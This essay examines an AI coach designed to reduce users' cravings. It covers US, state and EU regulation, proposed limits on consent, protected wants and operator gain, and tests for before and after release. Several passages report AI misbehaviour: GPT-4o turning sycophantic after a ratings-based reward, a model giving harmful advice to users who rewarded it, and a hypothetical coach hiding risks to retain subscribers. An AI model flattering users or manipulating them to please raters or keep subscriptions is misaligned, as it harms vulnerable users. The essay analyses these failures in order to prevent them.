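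Some safeguards might make a coach look more like a medical device. Under the guidance, a product isn't a wellness product if it refers to specific diseases or prompts people to take specific clinical action. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as it doesn't name a condition. These rules follow a passage about sensors that measure things like heart rate, so they may not apply to chatbots. If they do, a developer whose coach asks about mania and sends people to a doctor takes a legal risk that it could avoid by having the coach ask nothing. The FDA could fix this by stating that safety questions don't by themselves turn a wellness product into a device.

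Some low-risk devices fall into a middle category, for which the FDA doesn't currently enforce its requirements, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). One example is software that gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". Makers of fully regulated devices have to report certain adverse events, which is close to the last safeguard above. When the agency wrote this, it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen, who writes for a wellbeing app company, counted 1,614 authorised devices by September 2026 and still found no generative AI product for a mental health condition.

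New rules may come but haven't yet. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency's page for the paper says that it isn't draft guidance and doesn't propose any policy change. Comments were due by 19 October.

### State laws

According to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, there is no federal statute on AI therapy, so states have written their own. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts seven with bans. Ruder's list adds Colorado and Maine and omits Utah, which permits and regulates these chatbots. The table shows three different approaches.

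| State | Main rule | How a meditation coach could fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, including through AI | It is public self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy |
| Utah | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its makers may not sell what users tell it | It only plays scripted meditations, or nobody would reasonably expect it to help with a mental health condition |
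| California | A companion chatbot must disclose that it is AI and refer suicidal users to crisis services | It isn't the kind of human-like companion that the law covers |

The Illinois General Assembly's ban on AI therapy defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, and violations carry a penalty of up to $10,000 each. A coach that promised better mental health could easily fall under the ban, while one that promised calm probably wouldn't. The act exempts religious counselling only by clergy or other religious leaders, so a guru's chatbot might not qualify.

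The act could also make a supervised coach harder to offer than an unsupervised one. It bars licensed therapists in Illinois from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" or communicate therapeutically with clients. A therapist who let the coach interpret clients' answers after each session might break that rule, while a company that sold the same coach as self-help, with no therapist involved, might not.

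The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) excludes AI that only provides scripted output, "such as guided meditations or mindfulness exercises". A system like MindfulAgents writes new words for each user, so it couldn't rely on that exclusion. Coverage would depend on whether its conversations resembled therapy and whether a reasonable person would expect help with a mental health condition. A menu that includes "Panic Attack" makes that expectation more reasonable. The bill that created the law, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025), also gives makers a legal advantage if they keep a policy that meets its requirements.

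California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, according to Moen, but the state has a law on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies twelve states with such laws. Those in California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only chatbots with human-like features, so a coach with a name, a personality and a memory of earlier conversations is more likely to be covered than a plain menu of sessions. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state has also passed laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

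The crisis rules in these companion laws concern suicide. The accountant said she felt unreal and rather peaceful, so her answers wouldn't trigger those rules. Even a coach covered by the laws could respond by offering her a fifth session.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

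A coach might meet all these conditions if it hid the risks of meditation to stop a distressed user from cancelling her subscription, particularly if she then became seriously ill. It probably wouldn't meet them if it sincerely but wrongly told her to accept feeling unreal, because bad advice isn't necessarily manipulative. Most of the failures that the safeguards above would prevent are sincere mistakes of this kind.

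Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. This might protect a user whose depression amounts to a disability, but it wouldn't obviously protect one who is lonely or upset after missing a promotion.

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk software. It treats software as high-risk on medical grounds when the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment. In the EU as in the US, a developer who promises only relaxation can therefore avoid many of the duties that would apply to one who promises treatment. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' report describes mental health applications as high-risk under the Act, but that is too broad for a wellness coach.

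## What limits would the aim of reducing desire need?

A coach built to reduce desire should work only on a craving the user has named, leave the user's other goals alone, and not be rewarded for how little the user wants. It also needs checks from outside the conversation, because a user the coach has changed may approve of whatever it did. Published proposals support some of these limits. The rest are inferences from evidence on how AI systems influence people, and nobody has tested all of them together in a working coach.

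Three users might bring different problems to an AI coach. A man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day wants to stop craving them. A shop worker wants to stop minding when her manager screams at her in front of customers. A man whose wife died five weeks ago says that nothing matters any more. If the coach were rewarded for reducing desire, it would score best with the widower, who already wants almost nothing.

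| Limit | Smoker | Worker | Widower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user names the craving, and the coach leaves other goals alone | Cigarettes only | Her urge to replay the insults at 2 a.m., but not her objection to them | He has named no craving, so there is nothing to reduce |
| Some wants are never targets | Rarely matters | Protects her wish for fair treatment | Protects his wish for food, company and care |
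| The coach first asks whether circumstances can change | Nicotine patches, or evenings away from friends who smoke | A transfer, a union, another job | Nobody can undo the death, but someone could help with meals and paperwork |
| The user renews consent away from the sessions | A monthly message | A monthly message that her employer can't see | He is in no state to agree to want less |
| The user can reverse course | He can leave and go on smoking | She can decide to complain after all | He can start wanting things again without the coach calling it a setback |
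| Success means functioning and considered endorsement | Smoke-free days, and he is glad of them | She sleeps, and still feels able to complain | He eats, sleeps and sees people |
| People outside the sessions can raise concerns | His partner | A friend, but never her manager | His daughter |
| The operator discloses its gain, and an outsider audits it | An insurer saves money, and so does he | Her employer may get fewer complaints | A health service may get fewer requests for care |

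### Which wants may the coach work on?

According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, influencing people can be ethical if the system is open about it, works toward their own goals, and lets them make an informed refusal. Having the user name one craving in writing before the first session is a practical way to meet those conditions, although this rule is an inference. If a user who named smoking later mentions that he wishes he earned more, the coach does not try to reduce that desire, because he never asked for help with it.

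*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers a reason to think the smoker's craving is a fair target. It sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values. It proposes that an AI system should limit conflict between these layers. The craving conflicts with the smoker's goal of quitting, so weakening the craving reduces the conflict.

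The worker's layers conflict too, since she values decent treatment but keeps working for someone who humiliates her. A coach could end that conflict by helping her find another job or by persuading her that dignity is overrated. Either way, a measure of inner conflict would show an improvement.

The coach therefore also needs a list of wants that it may never weaken: food, safety, medical care, relationships, fair treatment and leaving the programme. Most of this list is inferred, but protecting relationships has a published precedent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, forbids a model from having any relationship with a user that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". Neither developers nor users can override that rule.

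A fixed list of protected desires would rule out some reasonable requests. Someone with health anxiety may want to stop craving reassurance from doctors, and someone who binges may want help with food. Therapists treat both problems, but the coach would have to decline, because it can't reliably distinguish a craving for reassurance from a sensible worry about a lump. The rule on relationships should protect people's wish for love and company but not every particular attachment, because a woman who wants to stop texting an abusive ex-boyfriend has good reason to ask for help.

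Because of the problem of adaptive preferences, the coach should also ask whether the user could change the situation instead of minding it less. Kanwal and Tran raise a similar concern when they warn that non-intervention is a poor standard where discrimination, addiction or violence has shaped what people want. The coach should ask early, before any exercise calms the user down. In the guilt experiments, people who had just meditated were less inclined to make amends, and calm might also make a worker less inclined to complain.

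The coach shouldn't judge her manager, though. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. In some, Claude labelled people it knew only from the user's account as "toxic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. A coach that has heard only the worker's side can still help her write down what happened and find someone with the authority to investigate.

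### Renewing consent and changing course

A smoker's agreement to coaching in January is weak evidence that he still agrees in June. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, describes how warmth, framing and gentle repetition can make a choice feel like the user's own. On this account, consent alone doesn't show that a decision is free. It also matters whether the person had real alternatives and their own reasons, and could have disagreed.

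The coach should therefore ask for consent again in a message outside the sessions, with "stop" as easy to choose as "continue". How long it should wait after a session is a guess, but experiments on values give some guidance. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before an AI conversation, independently of it, or after a delay. A short delay was enough in their own study, but they also cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values that had detectable effects four weeks later.

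After months of coaching, a user might need more than four weeks without it before his answer was informative. Someone who has just quit smoking shouldn't go that long without help, so he could use fixed recordings during the break. For now, the coach shouldn't ask the widower the question. It should ask him about suicidal thoughts, follow the handover rules, and offer no exercises in letting go.

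People need more than a cancel button to reverse course, because a coach can't restore an ambition on request and job vacancies close. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system unsure of what a person wants should keep that person's options open. For the accountant who missed her promotion, the system could keep a copy of what she wrote about the job before the coaching began. It could also tell her that applications for a similar post close on Friday, even if she now says she doesn't mind.

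### Measuring success without counting wants

User ratings are a poor substitute for counting a person's wants. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some people later regretted such conversations, including users who wrote "it wasn't me" after sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them.

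A better test is whether people can work, sleep, look after themselves and see others, and whether they endorse the result on reflection. Functioning well can also mislead. A worker might never miss a shift because she has stopped resisting, so somebody should also ask whether she would feel able to complain.

Success also requires that the user's other goals survive. Kanwal and Tran suggest a limit on how far a system may shift what someone wants. Write $\theta_t$ for the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the coach's strategy, and $\pi_0$ for a baseline such as no coaching. The coach's influence is the distance $d$ between the preferences one would expect in each case:

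$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\ E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

They cap this gap at every step, and also cap its sum over the whole period:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B$$

If a developer applied these caps to everything a person wants, the caps would sometimes rule out success. Suppose coaching lowers the smoker's craving by four points on a ten-point scale, and the craving stays at that lower level. With weekly measurements and a total budget $B$ of 30, he would exceed the budget in the eighth week merely because the craving had not returned.

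The caps make more sense for goals he didn't name. The developer should suspend the coach if coached smokers' interest in their work or friends falls more than a point below that of similar smokers who use recordings. This comparison works only for groups, because nobody can observe what a particular smoker would have wanted without coaching.

### Outside concerns and the operator's gain

*What 100+ Buddhists Think About AI* summarises conversations with teachers, researchers and practitioners, almost all of whom agreed that current AI can't replace relationship, community and physical presence. These are opinions, mostly from English speakers, but they are a modest reason to involve people who know the user. The widower's daughter may notice that he has stopped opening his post, which he might never mention to an AI coach.

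The user should choose this person in advance. The chosen person could send a concern to a human at the company but couldn't read conversations or change the coach's aims, since a controlling partner would abuse such powers. This proposal is an inference, and it offers little to people who have nobody to choose.

Operators may profit when users want less. Suppose an employer pays £10 a month per person to offer a coach to 1,000 staff, or £120,000 a year. If 50 of them stop asking for the raise of £4,160 a year that the underpaid care worker wanted, the employer saves £208,000 a year in wages. No published method seems to exist for auditing this kind of gain. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) comes closest, with a checklist under which organisations define the line between legitimate influence and manipulation, monitor conversations against it, review complaints, and tell users when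 an output is meant to influence them.

Disclosure alone would probably achieve little. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which most people who wrote with a biased AI model didn't notice its influence, and warnings didn't reduce that influence. An independent auditor could compare how often staff with the coach and staff still waiting for it ask for raises, complain or request transfers. If 10% of staff normally do any of these in a year and the coach halved that, the auditor would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

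### When the limits conflict

Suppose the accountant asks the coach to help her give up on becoming a manager. She has thought about it for weeks, and nobody is pressuring her. Respect for her choices is a reason to help. But she wants to give up a goal rather than a craving, and she missed the promotion recently, so she may be protecting herself from another disappointment.

If a user asks an AI coach to help her stop wanting a job, refusing would be paternalistic, since people drop ambitions all the time without anyone's permission. A reasonable compromise is for the coach to ease her craving now, leave the ambition alone for a month, and then ask whether she still wants to give it up. The delay does her little harm, because she can drop the ambition herself at any time. If she still wants to give it up, the coach can help her think through life without it, including what she would miss.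 It shouldn't run repeated exercises that make the job seem unattractive, and its reward should be the same whether she gives up or applies.

The smoker's freedom to change his mind can conflict with his original request. On his third day without cigarettes, he tells the coach to stop helping him quit. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a woman asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to disregard that and help her order some. The coach could show the smoker, once, a note he wrote to himself on the first day, and then do as he says. Some smokers will relapse because of this rule, but users would find it hard to leave a coach that could overrule them.

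Repeatedly asking the worker about her circumstances could become nagging. If she has decided to stay until she finds another job, she has already answered the question, and helping her sleep in the meantime is kind. The coach should ask at the start and whenever she renews her consent, but not in every session.

### Can anyone trust the user's endorsement?

Kanwal and Tran's version of endorsement shares the weakness of letting the final self judge, because it depends on how a person judges the whole process at the end. A person could approve because the coaching was good or merely because it was thorough. Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not worsen the factual errors on which preferences rest, which helps a little. If the worker is content only because the coach let her believe that complaints never succeed, her endorsement shouldn't count.

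Better information can't settle every case, though. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), some people's values genuinely change even though they become no better informed or more rational. The accountant may come to prefer a quiet life while knowing exactly what she knew when she wanted the promotion. In that case, no fact shows whether her new preference is an improvement or a loss.

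An alternative is to ask people beforehand how they want to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation and calls for research on people's preferences about such changes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which people begin voluntarily and generally welcome, with manipulation, which happens without their permission. According to that paper, people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works, so explaining the coach's methods to the accountant wouldn't rule out manipulation.

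Relying on wishes that people state in advance has the same drawback as relying on their judgement from before they started. A coach that held people to those wishes would disregard any later change of mind.

It is more useful to examine how a change came about. The accountant directed the change if she began it for her own reasons, heard the case for keeping her ambition, and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. An auditor can check much of this from records without deciding whether managing people is better than having free evenings. The method can still fail, because the coach may have supplied the reasons she now considers her own.

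The developer should compare what the user wrote before the coaching with what she tells an independent interviewer after several weeks without it, and ask whether anyone close to her is worried. If the two accounts disagree, neither is automatically right, so the developer shouldn't count the case as a success just because the later one is favourable.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

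A coach's behaviour will also depend on the general model it is built on. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which Anthropic published and uses in training, describes the character the company wants its models to have. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". That standard has the weakness just described, but a separate rule against influence that bypasses people's rational agency partly makes up for it.

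The constitution also asks Claude to support people emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other support, and to respect their decisions without moralising. In one of its examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing would have helped, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the grief reflects how much the person cared. A similar response would suit the widower much better than a lesson on attachment.

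OpenAI's rules forbid a model from steering users to pursue "an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts. A developer could argue that reducing desire is the developer's agenda, not the model's. OpenAI also lets developers give a model a particular viewpoint, and acknowledges that users may not know about it.

The rule on relationships is firmer. In OpenAI's example, a user feels like giving up on people, and the recommended reply is that a short break can be fine but talking to nobody could leave them lonelier. A coach that followed this example wouldn't praise the widower for needing no one.

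OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'. It would be sensible to offer a coach that aims to reduce desire only to adults, since teenagers are still finding out what they want.

Written rules don't guarantee good behaviour, and they may not suit every model. Anthropic's constitution, for example, covers its general-access models but doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's rules discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A coach could easily fail in the same way if its instructions list desires it should leave alone but its training rewards it for reducing desire, so developers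 need to change the reward as well as the instructions.

### Tests before release and measures afterwards

The tests below are inferences from the failures that researchers have observed in other systems.

- *Protected wants.* Simulated users mention food, safety or friends in passing, and reviewers count how often the coach weakens such a want. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort people's beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so a small test would miss failures this rare. At a rate of one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one. They should report vulnerable users separately, because Williams and colleagues' model gave harmful advice only to the few who rewarded it.
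- *Good news.* Testers give the coach a helpful fact, such as a new complaints procedure at the worker's company. The coach fails if it doesn't pass this on.
- *Leaving.* Simulated users ask to stop, some because they are bored and some because they feel worse. The coach should check on their safety and let them go without trying to persuade them to stay.
- *A randomised trial.* Volunteers who want to lose one craving get either the coach or recordings. Independent interviewers measure the craving, functioning and several unnamed goals at the start, at the end, and after at least a month without the coach. Showing that the coach doesn't weaken those goals by more than 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each group, even if nobody dropped out.

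After release, an independent auditor should follow the measures below, including among people who have left.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Strength of goals the user didn't name | It falls further than in a comparison group |
| Ability to work, sleep and keep up relationships | It gets worse, even if craving falls |
| Answers to the consent question | Almost nobody ever chooses to stop |
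| Requests to reverse course | The coach argues with the user |
| Concerns from people outside the sessions | Several describe the same change |
| Complaints, requests for raises and medical appointments | They fall among users but not among people still waiting |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Smokers who quit may need fewer appointments, and most users may renew their consent because the coach helps them. The company should therefore decide before release which results would make it suspend the coach, and give the power to suspend it to someone whose pay doesn't depend on keeping it running.
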